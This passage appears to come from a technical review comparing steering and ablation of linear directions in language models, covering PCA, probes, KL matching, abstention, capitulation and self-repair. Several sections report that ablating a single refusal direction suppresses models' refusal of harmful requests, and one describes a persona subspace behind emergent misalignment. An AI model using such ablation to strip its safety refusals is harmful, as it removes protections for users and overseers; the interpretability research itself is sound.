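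The advantage of intermediate directions was less stable. In the main sentiment runs, the probe's input was the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained the first 24 words and the closing phrase. Sadeghi and Becker ran a control that used the same text format for both. The table gives each direction's effect as a multiple of the mean difference's effect at the same KL.

| Concept | Model | λ = τ, original texts | λ = τ, matched texts | Selected direction, original texts | Selected direction, matched texts |
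| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

With matched texts, the sentiment gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen, and the direction at λ = τ steered much more weakly. The sentiment results then looked more like those for truthfulness. The large ratio for truthfulness in Gemma comes mainly from a weaker mean difference, whose effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 in the control, which left out an instruction from the prompt. Even in that case, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were.

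The same ordering held under the gated rotation described earlier, in all four combinations where it reached the target KL.

The probe and mean-difference directions differed less in their effects for a third concept, "I don't know". The probe's effect on uncertain wrong answers was 12 percentage points smaller than the mean difference's in Llama, 2 points smaller in Qwen and about the same in Gemma.

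Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between models, using linear maps fitted to neutral text. A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probe. A transferred mean difference kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. This share was smaller than the probe's in 11 of 12 cases. Losses can be hard to see in AUROC when it is close to 1, and on a scale without that ceiling the steering share was smaller in nine cases. Some of the loss in steering may also come from the maps, which fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text.

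### How PCA directions perform

*AxBench* tests PCA, which isn't in the family that Sadeghi and Becker tested. It compares PCA with the mean difference, a logistic probe and linear artificial tomography (LAT) for 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. LAT pairs states at random regardless of label, rescales each difference to length 1 and applies PCA. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines an AI judge's ratings of how well the text includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

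| Method | Detection, AUROC | Steering score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA of positive states | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The probe detected concepts as well as the mean difference did, but it steered slightly worse than PCA, which was a poor detector. This agrees with Sadeghi and Becker's result, although *AxBench* did not match KL and chose the best strength separately for each concept. All four methods steered weakly compared with prompting the model, which scored 0.894.

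PCA did much better in a study that applied it to paired differences. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry or refusing to answer. They built each direction from 16 source prompts, varying which text the model read and whether they used the hidden state at its last token or the average over all tokens. The table shows success rates for Gemma 2 9B. An answer counts as a success if it shows the target behaviour and remains readable.

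| Source text | Hidden state | Mean difference | PCA of differences | PCA without subtraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt only | Last token | 76.7% | 82.7% | 43.0% |
| Prompt only | Average | 64.3% | 63.2% | 7.8% |
| Prompt and answer | Last token | 63.7% | 63.7% | 29.2% |
| Prompt and answer | Average | 78.6% | 82.6% | 10.2% |
| Answer only | Last token | 49.6% | 42.7% | 19.2% |
| Answer only | Average | 32.4% | 54.0% | 5.5% |

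PCA of differences has an average success rate of 64.8% over the six rows, compared with 60.9% for the mean difference. Most of that lead comes from the last row, and the mean difference is ahead in two of the others. The choice of source mattered far more, with the mean difference's success rate ranging from 32.4% to 78.6% across sources. Ye and colleagues argue that the best source is a hidden state from just before the model produces the behaviour, rather than one from text that already shows it.

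They also projected the PCA direction out of steering vectors made by averaging the hidden states of prompts and answers. This cut success from 52.1% to 30.5% in Gemma, by 8 percentage points in Llama, and by 19 in Qwen. The averaged vectors therefore contained much of the direction that PCA had found. This experiment doesn't test directional ablation, because the projection changed the added steering vector rather than the model's hidden states.

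*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses PCA to choose the coordinates for steering rather than the direction. The method maps a hidden state into a space whose coordinates include products of the original ones, and keeps the main PCA components there. It then shifts the state along the difference between the class averages in that space, and maps the result back. A straight shift in the new space is a curved path through the original one. The abstract calls the baseline "linear PCA-based steering", but the baseline defined in the paper is the ordinary mean difference.

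Across eight traits in two small models, the curved method had the larger effect in 10 of 16 comparisons, the straight one in five, and one was a tie. In Llama 3.2 1B, the curved method raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for the straight one. But for rudeness in free text, the straight method raised the judge's score by 86 points out of 100, compared with 26 for the curved one. In Phi-3.5-mini, straight steering changed the four multiple-choice behaviours by less than 3 points each, while curved steering changed one of them by 93. The gap could be this large because the straight edits were too weak. Comparing the methods at equal KL would have ruled this out.

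### Why the rankings of PCA differ

Much of the disagreement comes from applying PCA to different data. *AxBench* used only positive examples and subtracted their mean, so its PCA direction reflects how those examples vary and contains no information about the difference between the classes. In the two-dimensional example, this gives a direction 47° from the mean difference, almost exactly along the topic direction. LAT applies PCA to differences between pairs of states from both classes. If the pairs are drawn at random, the covariance of these differences is 2Σ, where Σ is the covariance of all the states. Apart from rescaling the differences to length 1, LAT is therefore PCA of all the states. *AxBench* also doesn't describe a step for choosing the sign, so some of its PCA directions may have pointed away from the concept.

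Ye and colleagues first subtracted matched negative examples, which removes much of the variation unrelated to the target. They then centred the differences, which could have discarded the target behaviour, as in the example. The method probably kept the behaviour because some pairs expressed it more strongly than others, so the differences varied most along the direction they shared.

A further experiment suggests that PCA and the mean difference perform more similarly when the differences are cleaner. Ye and colleagues recorded the model's state just before the behaviour. They then subtracted its state when given the same final question and unfinished answer, but without the instructions or examples that induced the behaviour. With ordinary negative examples, PCA's success rate had been higher than the mean's by 17 percentage points in Gemma, 13 in Llama and 7 in Qwen. With the closer match,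 the two were equal in Gemma, and PCA led by about 4 points in Llama and Qwen. Both methods also succeeded more often in all three models.

Like *AxBench*, Ye and colleagues did not match KL. They reported the best result over a grid of layers and strengths, so their scores measure how well each direction can perform when tuned, rather than how well it performs for a given shift in the output distribution. PCA of differences may or may not keep its small lead at equal KL.

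### Agreement among the pairs

If every pair had the same difference, the mean difference and uncentred PCA would give the same direction. When the differences scatter, no single direction matches them all. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether this scatter predicts how well steering works. For each of 36 multiple-choice datasets, Braun computed a mean difference from 250 pairs at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat and added it while the model answered 500 other questions.

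The predictor was the average cosine between each pair's difference and the mean difference. In the two-dimensional example, this cosine is 0.89 for every pair. Datasets with a higher average cosine had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering moved the answer the wrong way. In the six datasets where steering worked worst, the differences scattered widely, and some were orthogonal to the mean difference.

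The link with effect size partly follows from the method. If all differences have length L and their average cosine with the mean difference is c, the mean difference has length cL. Braun added it without rescaling, so the edit was weaker for datasets with scattered differences and probably also caused less KL divergence. The link with wrong-way answers is better evidence, because the vector's length doesn't affect the sign of the change when edits are small.

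Braun also found that steering worked better on datasets where the mean difference separated positive from negative states more clearly. This is only a tendency, since Gemma's mean difference steered truthfulness despite separating the classes poorly. In another experiment, Braun built the pairs with seven kinds of prompt, some of which included instructions or worked examples. The resulting directions differed, but they steered about equally well overall and tended to succeed on the same datasets. A researcher can therefore measure the agreement among pairs before steering, though the evidence covers one model and one operator.

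### What a high-variance direction implies for ablation

These experiments steered by addition or rotation, so they don't show which direction is best to ablate. The small-edit formulas suggest that it may differ from the best direction for steering. PCA of the hidden states picks the direction along which u·h has the largest standard deviation σ, which makes ablation's coefficients large. If u·h is positive on some prompts and negative on others, its mean m is small, and the ratio |m|/√(m² + σ²) derived earlier is close to zero. The formulas therefore predict that ablating such a direction should cause a large KL divergence but little net change in behaviour, though this has not been measured here.

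The two-dimensional example shows how much ablating each direction changes the states. The average state is (0, 0), so m is zero throughout. The last row is for LEACE, the erasure method described earlier.

| Edit | Mean square coefficient | Distance left between class averages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 4 |
| Ablate PCA of all states | 20.6 | 2.6 |
| Ablate mean difference | 13 | 0 |
| Ablate PCA of differences, centred | 10 | 4 |
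| Ablate probe | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| LEACE | 4.9 | 0 |

If the output is equally sensitive in every direction, KL is proportional to the middle column. Ablating the PCA direction then causes the most KL and still leaves about two-thirds of the distance between the classes. Ablating the probe direction leaves about as much of the distance but causes less than a seventh of that KL. LEACE removes the whole distance with less than half the KL of ablating the mean difference, because it measures the concept along the probe direction and moves the state along the mean difference.

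An intervention can change a model's behaviour on individual prompts while barely changing the average. Suppose the log-odds of a behaviour are 2 on half of the prompts and −2 on the rest, so the model shows the behaviour 88.1% of the time on the first half, 11.9% on the second and 50% overall. Ablation sets both rates to 50%, which moves every prompt by 38 percentage points at an average KL of 0.328 nats but leaves the overall rate unchanged. Additive steering that subtracts 2.37 from the log-odds on every prompt causes the same KL and lowers the overall rate to 21%. Reporting only the average rate would therefore hide the effect of ablation.

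Affine ablation wouldn't avoid this cost, because it removes only m from the coefficient, and σ is the larger part for a high-variance direction.

The prediction also assumes that the output is sensitive to the ablated direction, and high variance along a direction doesn't guarantee this. But high-variance directions are not generally inert, since the strongest of Luo and colleagues' PCA-subspace directions had larger effects than the strongest isotropic ones.

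## Experiments that add and ablate the same direction

A few researchers have both added and ablated the same direction or small set of directions. This rules out the way they estimated the direction as the cause of any difference in results between the two edits, but the layers, the test prompts or the size of the edit could still cause one. None of these experiments matched KL divergence.

### Clarifying questions in Llama 3.3 70B

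Jalal-Kamali ran Llama 3.3 70B on 100 everyday requests, such as one to comfort a friend whose father had just died. The model answered most directly, but on 42 it produced what Jalal-Kamali calls a derail, usually a clarifying question. The direction was the difference between the average hidden states for these two groups, taken at layer 40 just before the model began to answer. Jalal-Kamali computed it from half of the requests and tested it on the other half.

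Adding the direction at layer 40 changed the derail rate steadily with the coefficient, and the answers stayed fluent even at the extremes.

| α | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Derails | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

Jalal-Kamali ablated the same direction by projecting it out at all 80 layers, then swapped the two halves of the data and repeated the experiment. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82.

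| Requests tested | Derails, unedited | Learned direction ablated | Random direction ablated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half | 21 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Second half | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

Ablating the learned direction turned 14 derails into ordinary answers in the first half and created two new ones. In the second half, it removed 18 derails and created none. The two new derails are probably noise, since ablating the random direction also changed the labels of four answers in the first half.

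The random ablation changed the wording of most answers but hardly moved the derail rate. Changed wording is a very sensitive measure of disturbance. The model always chose its most probable next token, so one different token early in an answer could change everything after it.

A random direction is also a weak control for ablation. A hidden state's component along it is typically only about 1% of the state's length here, so ablating it removes little. The component along the learned direction was probably larger, though Jalal-Kamali doesn't report it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes a stricter control, which ablates random directions along which the hidden states vary about as much as they do along the learned direction. Ablating these directions caused a relative drop of at most 0.004 in any of the paper's 32 test cases, so removing that much variance did little damage by itself there.

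On the first 50 requests, ablation left a derail rate of 18%, close to the 16% from adding with α = −3. Stronger subtraction reduced the rate to zero. Subtraction can push a component well below zero, whereas ablation always sets it to zero. If the model's ordinary answers have a component below zero, ablation would leave the hidden states partway between those of derailed and ordinary answers, which might explain some of the remaining derails. Affine ablation could test this by setting the component to its average over ordinary answers.

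Ablation and subtraction with α = −3 had similar effects, so whichever caused less KL divergence on these requests was the more efficient way to suppress derails. Jalal-Kamali didn't measure the KL divergence of either edit.

### Refusal in one to five dimensions

Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied safety refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request. They found that adding a single direction could induce refusal and ablating the same direction could suppress it. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B to test whether this also holds for instructed refusal, in which a model declines a harmless question because it has been instructed to refuse everything (*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*).

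They also allowed for a behaviour that needs more than one direction. From 200 paired differences, they built subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in three ways:

- K-means, which sorts the differences into groups and takes the average of each group, so that a single group gives the mean difference;
- PCA of the differences, with centring;
- singular value decomposition (SVD), which gives the same directions as PCA without centring.

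Addition moves the hidden state by a chosen combination of these directions, while ablation removes all of its components within the subspace. Wang and colleagues counted an addition as successful if the model coherently refused a harmless question, and an ablation as successful if the model gave a coherent answer without refusing.

For safety refusal, they got the same result as Arditi and colleagues. Adding one direction worked nearly as well as adding several, and ablating one direction was enough to suppress refusal of harmful requests. All three ways of building the subspace worked in Qwen, but only K-means and SVD worked in Llama. One would expect this if the harmful and harmless prompts differ mainly by a constant shift, which centring removes.

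Instructed refusal was harder to control, and the two operators failed differently. In Llama, the benefit of adding more K-means directions largely levelled off at three, while ablation didn't work with any number of directions up to five, for harmful or harmless requests, with or without an instruction to refuse. In Qwen, ablation changed how often the model refused but also made many answers incoherent. The incoherence began at three dimensions and lowered the success score, because incoherent answers count as failures. The subspaces for safety refusal also did little to suppress instructed refusal.

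Extra dimensions affect addition and ablation differently. A researcher who adds a combination of five directions can set four of the coefficients to zero, so a thorough search should never do worse with five than with one. Ablation always removes the hidden state's entire component in the subspace. With PCA and SVD, each larger subspace contains the smaller ones, so ablating it moves the hidden state at least as far as ablating a smaller one. The incoherence in Qwen may therefore reflect larger edits, and measuring KL for each subspace would show how much larger they were.

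Wang and colleagues conclude that instructed refusal has a richer geometry than safety refusal. Their results may also be explained by the different texts they used to extract the two kinds of direction. They took the safety-refusal directions from hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model answered, and the instructed-refusal directions from hidden states at the end of an answer that had already refused or complied. Ye and colleagues' comparison of sources, described earlier, suggests that such late states can give weaker steering directions. A direction that represents having refused may not be the one that causes a model to start refusing.

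### Giving up a correct answer

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked eight Qwen and Llama models 568 trivia questions and objected to their correct answers in four ways, such as by expressing doubt or claiming that an expert disagreed. A flip occurs when the model replaces its correct answer with a wrong one.

For each model, they computed the mean difference between hidden states that preceded a flip and those that preceded a firm answer to the same question. They treated this direction as usable only if it distinguished flips from firm answers on questions left out of the calculation with an AUROC of at least 0.70, and did clearly better than directions computed from shuffled labels. Five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters failed this test, and the three larger models passed.

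Aamir and Bin Adil then projected the direction out at every layer in two of the models that passed the validation test. As a control, they did the same in Qwen2.5 1.5B, where the direction had failed the test. They left out Qwen2.5 14B because of a spending limit.

| Model | AUROC | Validation | Flip rate, unedited | Change after ablation, in points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
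| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | Failed | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | Passed | 21.2% | 1.4 | −2.0 to 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.720 | Passed | not run | not run | not run |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | Passed | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Ablation removed about a quarter of the flips in Qwen2.5 7B and had no clear effect in the other two models. Aamir and Bin Adil argue that the further a direction clears the validation threshold, the more ablating it changes behaviour. Three models are too few to establish this, and the estimated effects don't follow that order. Ablating the rejected direction reduced flips slightly, while ablating the one in Llama did not.

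The control is also weaker than it looks. Its interval includes a reduction of 4.8 points, so the rejected direction may have had as large an effect as the accepted one had in Qwen2.5 7B. The two estimates differ by 2.7 points, about one standard error. Because the control comes from another model, it also can't show how Qwen2.5 7B responds to ablation in general. Ablating random directions in Qwen2.5 7B would have tested that. The Llama result is more informative, because its interval excludes an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5 7B. But 13% of Llama's answers in this experiment fell into repetition, both with and without ablation.

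The study counted only questions that the model first answered correctly in both conditions. If ablation made the model get some questions wrong before the user objected, the study excluded those questions, so its results do not include that loss of accuracy.

Aamir and Bin Adil did not try adding the direction. They point out that if removing it reduces flips, adding it should increase them, and that a failure of this symmetry would be informative. But the two changes need not be equal in percentage points. Removing the direction lowered the flip rate from 17.8% to 13.0%, a drop of 0.37 in log-odds. An equal rise in log-odds would take the rate from 17.8% to 23.9%, a change of 6.1 points instead of 4.8.

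### What else changes with the operator

Experiments that add and ablate the same direction usually do so at different layers. Wang and colleagues added the direction at a single layer, choosing the layer and strength on a validation set, but ablated it throughout the middle third of the network without tuning. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), which takes directions from the speech of people with aphasia, adds them using the best of eight layers and eight strengths but ablates them after every layer. It also adds them in intact models but ablates them in models with disabled attention heads, to test whether ablation restores normal speech.

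Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, measured how much layer coverage matters. They computed a direction for instructed refusal in Gemma 2 2B and edited the component along it in several ways, testing each edit on 100 prompts. The single-site edits changed the component only at the last prompt token in layer 15.

| Edit | Where | Change in refusal, in points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
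| Set to the average for refusals | One layer and token | 29 | 18 to 39 |
| Set to the average for answers | One layer and token | −6 | −11 to −2 |
| Set to zero | One layer and token | −5 | −10 to −1 |
| Directional ablation | All layers and tokens | −45 | −55 to −35 |

When every edit acts at a single site, inducing refusal looks about five times as easy as suppressing it. When ablation acts everywhere and addition still acts at one site, suppression looks easier, so the same direction in the same model can support either conclusion. Ablating to zero or to the average for answers made little difference here, so the choice of origin probably doesn't explain why suppression at one site was weak.

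Wang and colleagues' ablation failed to suppress instructed refusal in Llama, possibly because it stopped two-thirds of the way up the network and later layers could write the component back. The two studies also used different models and computed their directions from different data. Che and Li used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they told the model to answer or refuse, whereas Wang and colleagues used completed answers. Any of these differences could explain why ablation worked for Che and Li but not for Wang and colleagues.

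Applying both operators at every layer would be an unfair comparison. If the layers themselves left the component along u unchanged, adding α at each of 80 layers would raise it by 80α, while projecting it out 80 times would have the same effect as projecting it out once. A single-layer comparison avoids this problem, but later layers can then restore what ablation removed. For edits at many layers, matching the KL divergence of the whole edit gives a better comparison than matching the number of layers.

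Researchers also tend to test addition where a behaviour is absent and ablation where it is present. Wang and colleagues added the direction on harmless questions, which the models normally answer, and ablated it on prompts meant to make them refuse. When the behaviour rate starts near zero for addition and near 100% for ablation, addition can only raise it and ablation can only lower it. Jalal-Kamali avoided most of this problem by testing both operators on the same requests, where the rate started at about 40% and could move either way.

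A limit of this kind may explain an extreme result in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026). Removing a mean-difference direction linked to spatial reasoning at layer 8 caused a selective loss of 75.7 percentage points, while adding it there changed no task's score by more than 1.2 points. If the model already has enough of the component, adding more may not help. The score also measures an ability, which adding a direction can't raise as freely as it can raise the rate of a habit such as asking questions.

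When KL is not matched, an operator may also look better because it disturbed the model more, and the success rate alone doesn't show this. *Concepts Are Distributions* (2026) edits how vision-language models represent an image. Projecting out the global average direction removed the target object from the caption in 86.0% of cases but preserved only 14.1% of the rest of the caption.

### Swapping one value in both directions

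Che and Li avoided several of these problems in another experiment, on abstention, in which a model says it doesn't know the answer. They paired questions about things the model knew, such as the director of a famous film, with questions of the same type about things it didn't know. They took the direction to be the mean difference between the hidden states for unknown and known names, at layer 15 and the last token of the name.

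They then exchanged the components of each pair. *Installation* gives a known question the component of its unknown partner, and *removal* gives the unknown question the component of its known partner. Both edits are affine ablations with the partner's component as the reference value. If the unknown question's component is 5 and the known question's is 2, installation moves the known question's hidden state by 3 and removal moves the unknown question's by −3. Both edits use the same layer and token, move the hidden state the same distance, and set the component to a value that the model produces naturally.

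The table gives abstention rates. The last two columns show each edit's effect as a share of the natural gap between unknown and known questions.

| Model | Known | Known, installed | Unknown | Unknown, removed | Installation | Removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 70.0% | 74.8% | 71.8% | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30.4% | 37.8% | 58.1% | 41.2% | 0.27 | 0.61 |

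In Llama, installing the component was almost enough to make the model treat a known name as unknown, but removing it changed very little. Gemma showed the opposite pattern. The asymmetry in Llama is just as clear in log-odds, where installation raised abstention by 1.69 and removal lowered it by 0.15, so floor and ceiling effects don't explain it.

Both edits use the same rule and move the hidden states equally far, so the operator can't cause the asymmetry either. The asymmetry must come from how the model responds to the two groups of prompts. A study that adds a direction on one group of prompts and ablates it on another could find a similar gap even if the two operators were equally effective. The KL may still differ between groups when the hidden states move equally far, because the output may be more sensitive on one group.

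One explanation is that the model carries the same information in more than one place. Suppose a behaviour depends on two features, A and B, both absent from known questions and present in unknown ones.

| Rule for the behaviour | Install A where both are absent | Remove A where both are present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needs A or B | Behaviour appears | Behaviour remains |
| Needs both A and B | Behaviour stays absent | Behaviour disappears |

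Llama's results resemble the "or" rule, and Gemma's resemble the "and" rule. Later layers might also compensate for a removal, which would produce the same pattern as the "or" rule.

Another test by Che and Li suggests that the direction plays a larger role in Llama than removing it indicates. They reduced abstention with an edit at layer 12, then restored the natural component at layer 15 without undoing the earlier edit. This reversed 26% of the reduction, so some of the effect passed through the direction. In Gemma, the same test reversed only 9%.

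### Sufficiency and necessity

Researchers often take successful addition as evidence that a direction is sufficient for a behaviour, and successful ablation as evidence that it is necessary. Jalal-Kamali does this, as do Wang and colleagues. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) limits necessity to a particular distribution of inputs and sufficiency to a particular context. The experiments suggest that these limits matter, as does the size of the edit.

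A large addition can produce a behaviour by pushing a feature to values that never occur naturally. Che and Li tested this with a sparse autoencoder feature that earlier researchers had linked to unknown names in Gemma 2 2B. Adding the feature's direction at about twice the length of the hidden state, from the name to the end of the prompt, raised abstention from 33% to 79%. They then set the feature's value directly, at only the last token of the name. A high but natural value of about 15 raised abstention by 1.5 points, which could be chance. A value of about 117 raised it by 12 points, but the feature never exceeded 32 on unedited questions. Addition showed that the feature can cause abstention, but the feature's natural variation explains little of when the model abstains.

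Jalal-Kamali's rate of 86% at α = 12 has the same limitation, because the added vector was about as long as the hidden state. It shows that adding a vector of that size is sufficient to cause derails on requests of this kind, but not whether the natural difference between the two groups of requests is sufficient. Installing the component of one group in the other would test that. Controls at matched KL strengthen the case for a specific direction, but as Raj notes, they don't show that it is the model's only representation of the behaviour.

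Eliminating a behaviour by strong subtraction doesn't show that the model needs the direction to produce it. At α = −12, Jalal-Kamali's edit probably pushed many hidden states towards the opposite of a derail, whereas ablation only removes the component along the direction. Ablation is therefore the better test of dependence. It removed 57% of the derails in one half of the data and 78% in the other, so on these requests the model depended on the direction for most but not all derails. In Qwen2.5 7B, ablation removed about 27% of flips.

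Ablation can have no effect for several reasons. If several features carry the same behaviour, removing one leaves the others in place, whereas pushing along any one of them can still reveal its effect. For this reason, *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies features linked to a model's personas, uses addition in both directions instead of ablation. The paper acknowledges that addition takes hidden states outside their usual distribution. *Refit the Probe* raises a related objection to ablation, that removing one direction often leaves the information available elsewhere in the same layer. The null results for capitulation and instructed refusal in Llama 3.1 8B therefore show that those particular ablations failed, not that the behaviours have no linear representation in the model.

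Adding a subspace and removing it can both have the expected effect while testing different things. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies a model that gives harmful answers on many subjects after training on bad advice in one area. Projecting a small subspace out of the hidden states throughout that training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Adding the subspace's directions to the original model, without that training, raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%. The projection tested whether the model needs the subspace to learn the behaviour, while the addition tested whether the subspace can produce the behaviour in a model that hasn't learned it. Nadaf calls the subspace necessary and sufficient, but the projection also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach, so it may have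 blocked learning more broadly than "necessary" suggests.

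## Inspection of the network after each edit

If a behaviour is unchanged after ablation, the model may not need the ablated direction, or the same information may survive elsewhere in the network. Behavioural tests alone can't distinguish these cases, so several researchers have looked inside the network after an edit to find out what ablation leaves behind and how later layers use an added vector.

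### Fitting a second probe after ablation

*Refit the Probe* tests whether ablating a probe's direction removes the information that the probe read. It uses small networks trained on three tasks in which the right answer can change with every token:

- parity, or whether a string of 0s and 1s has contained an odd or even number of 1s so far;
- permutation tracking, or the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of three objects, with six possible answers;
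- bracket depth, or how many brackets are open at each point, up to a maximum of 10.

The networks have four layers and hidden states of 128 numbers. They come in five designs: transformers, two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2), and two older recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU). The state-space models carry a running summary forward instead of using attention. Training each design four times on each task gives 60 networks.

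For each network, the test trains a linear probe to predict the answer from the hidden states at one layer, projects out the probe's direction, and trains a new probe on the edited hidden states. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. Accuracy stayed at 1.000 for a transformer on bracket depth and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for Mamba on parity. A probe for more than two answers uses several directions, and a new probe could still recover the answer after all of them were removed at once.

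The paper explains this with a hidden state that holds the same value twice, h = (y, y), where y is 0 or 1. If the probe reads only the first coordinate, its direction is (1, 0) and ablation gives (0, y). The old probe now always reads 0, but a new probe can read y from the second coordinate. If later layers use the first coordinate, the network fails at its task even though y is still available. If they use the second, the network works as before even though it depends entirely on y. The size of the drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the network needs y.

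The result depends on how the researcher chose the direction. In the same example, the mean difference between states with y = 1 and y = 0 is (1, 1). Projecting that out turns every state into (0, 0), which erases both copies. More generally, ablating the mean difference between two classes makes their averages equal at that layer, so by Belrose and colleagues' theorem no new linear probe can recover the class there. The finding therefore applies to probe directions, but not directly to the mean-difference directions used in most of the ablation experiments described earlier. Those ablations can still leave information in non-linear form, at other tokens, or in other layers.

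Additive steering moves every state by the same vector, so a new probe needs only a different threshold to be as accurate as the old one.

### Removing every readable direction

*Refit the Probe* uses the repeated projection from *Null It Out* to remove more of the information, stopping when no linear probe beats chance or after 100 directions. It then deletes all of these directions while the network runs. The table gives the results for parity, where chance is 0.5, and permutation tracking, where chance is 0.167. The drop is the share of the network's above-chance accuracy that the deletion destroys.

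| Task | Network | Probe accuracy after erasure | Drop | Drop, random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity | Transformer | 0.656 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity | Mamba | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Parity | Mamba-2 | 0.517 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Parity | LSTM | 0.859 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Parity | GRU | 0.646 | 0.779 | 0.024 |
| Permutations | Transformer | 0.194 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| Permutations | Mamba | 0.222 | 0.974 | 0.010 |
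| Permutations | Mamba-2 | 0.184 | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| Permutations | LSTM | 0.561 | 0.925 | 0.000 |
| Permutations | GRU | 0.349 | 0.853 | 0.028 |

In the main text's results, removing a single direction lowered performance on these tasks by 0 to 4.9%. Removing the whole subspace lowered it by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten cases, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by at most 3.9%. An appendix lists larger single-direction drops for parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so the difference between removing one direction and removing the subspace may be smaller than it appears from the main text.

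The erasure was often incomplete. In the LSTM on parity, a new probe still reached 86% accuracy after the network had lost almost all of its ability. By the paper's own standard, this loss can't show that the network needed the information, because the information was still there. Mamba-2 gives the clearest evidence, since its probes fell almost to chance on both tasks and the network lost 97% to 98% of its above-chance accuracy. But in one of the four Mamba runs on parity, erasing 23 directions left a probe at chance and the network still solved the task as well as before.

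For bracket depth, erasure always reached the limit of 100 directions out of 128, an edit so large that deleting 100 random directions destroyed 31% to 64% of the networks' above-chance accuracy. The comparison is more informative with only 32 directions, where the transformer lost 83% of that accuracy with the probe's directions and 4% with random ones. The random subspaces have the same number of directions as the learned ones, but may differ in the variance they remove or the KL divergence they cause.

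The paper found the same pattern in two larger pretrained models fine-tuned on parity. Deleting up to 256 of their 768 dimensions reduced performance by 71% in Pythia-160M and 89% in Mamba-130M, while deleting random directions reduced it by 2.4% and 1.3%. Ablating a single direction reduced Pythia's performance by at most 3.6% on average at any layer.

The layer where a probe was most accurate was also a poor guide to where ablation would have a large effect. On bracket depth, the probe in Mamba-130M was most accurate at the last layer, where ablating its direction lowered performance by less than 1%. Four layers earlier, the same kind of ablation lowered performance by 46%. Someone who had ablated only at the last layer would have concluded that the model barely used bracket depth.

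### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can also undo an ablation. If the edit covers only one layer, attention can copy the missing information from tokens that still have it, or a later layer can recompute it from a surviving copy and write it back along u. Other parts of the network can also push the output back towards what it was without restoring the component, which researchers call self-repair.

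Researchers first saw a network compensate for ablation in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences in which Mary and John go somewhere, John gives something away, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. When they ablated the attention heads that copy her name to the output, backup heads partly took over. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) found that ablating one attention layer made another compensate, and that late layers normally lower the probability of the model's top choice. Both effects appeared in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and could train it to keep backups.

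Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to individual heads and ordinary text, where self-repair was noisy and incomplete. They traced part of it to the normalization rescaling described earlier, and part to a small set of neurons that normally erase what earlier components have written and have less to erase after an ablation.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that later components mostly don't react to damage. It studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Each prompt had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted, which made one statement true and the other false. A dose λ set the values of the important neurons. At λ = 1 a neuron keeps its normal value,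 at λ = −1 it takes the value it has on the partner prompt, and at λ = 0 it takes the midpoint.

If a later unit switched on only after damage, its contribution to the verdict would stay flat and then rise as λ fell. Instead, the contributions followed a straight line,

contribution = b + γλ

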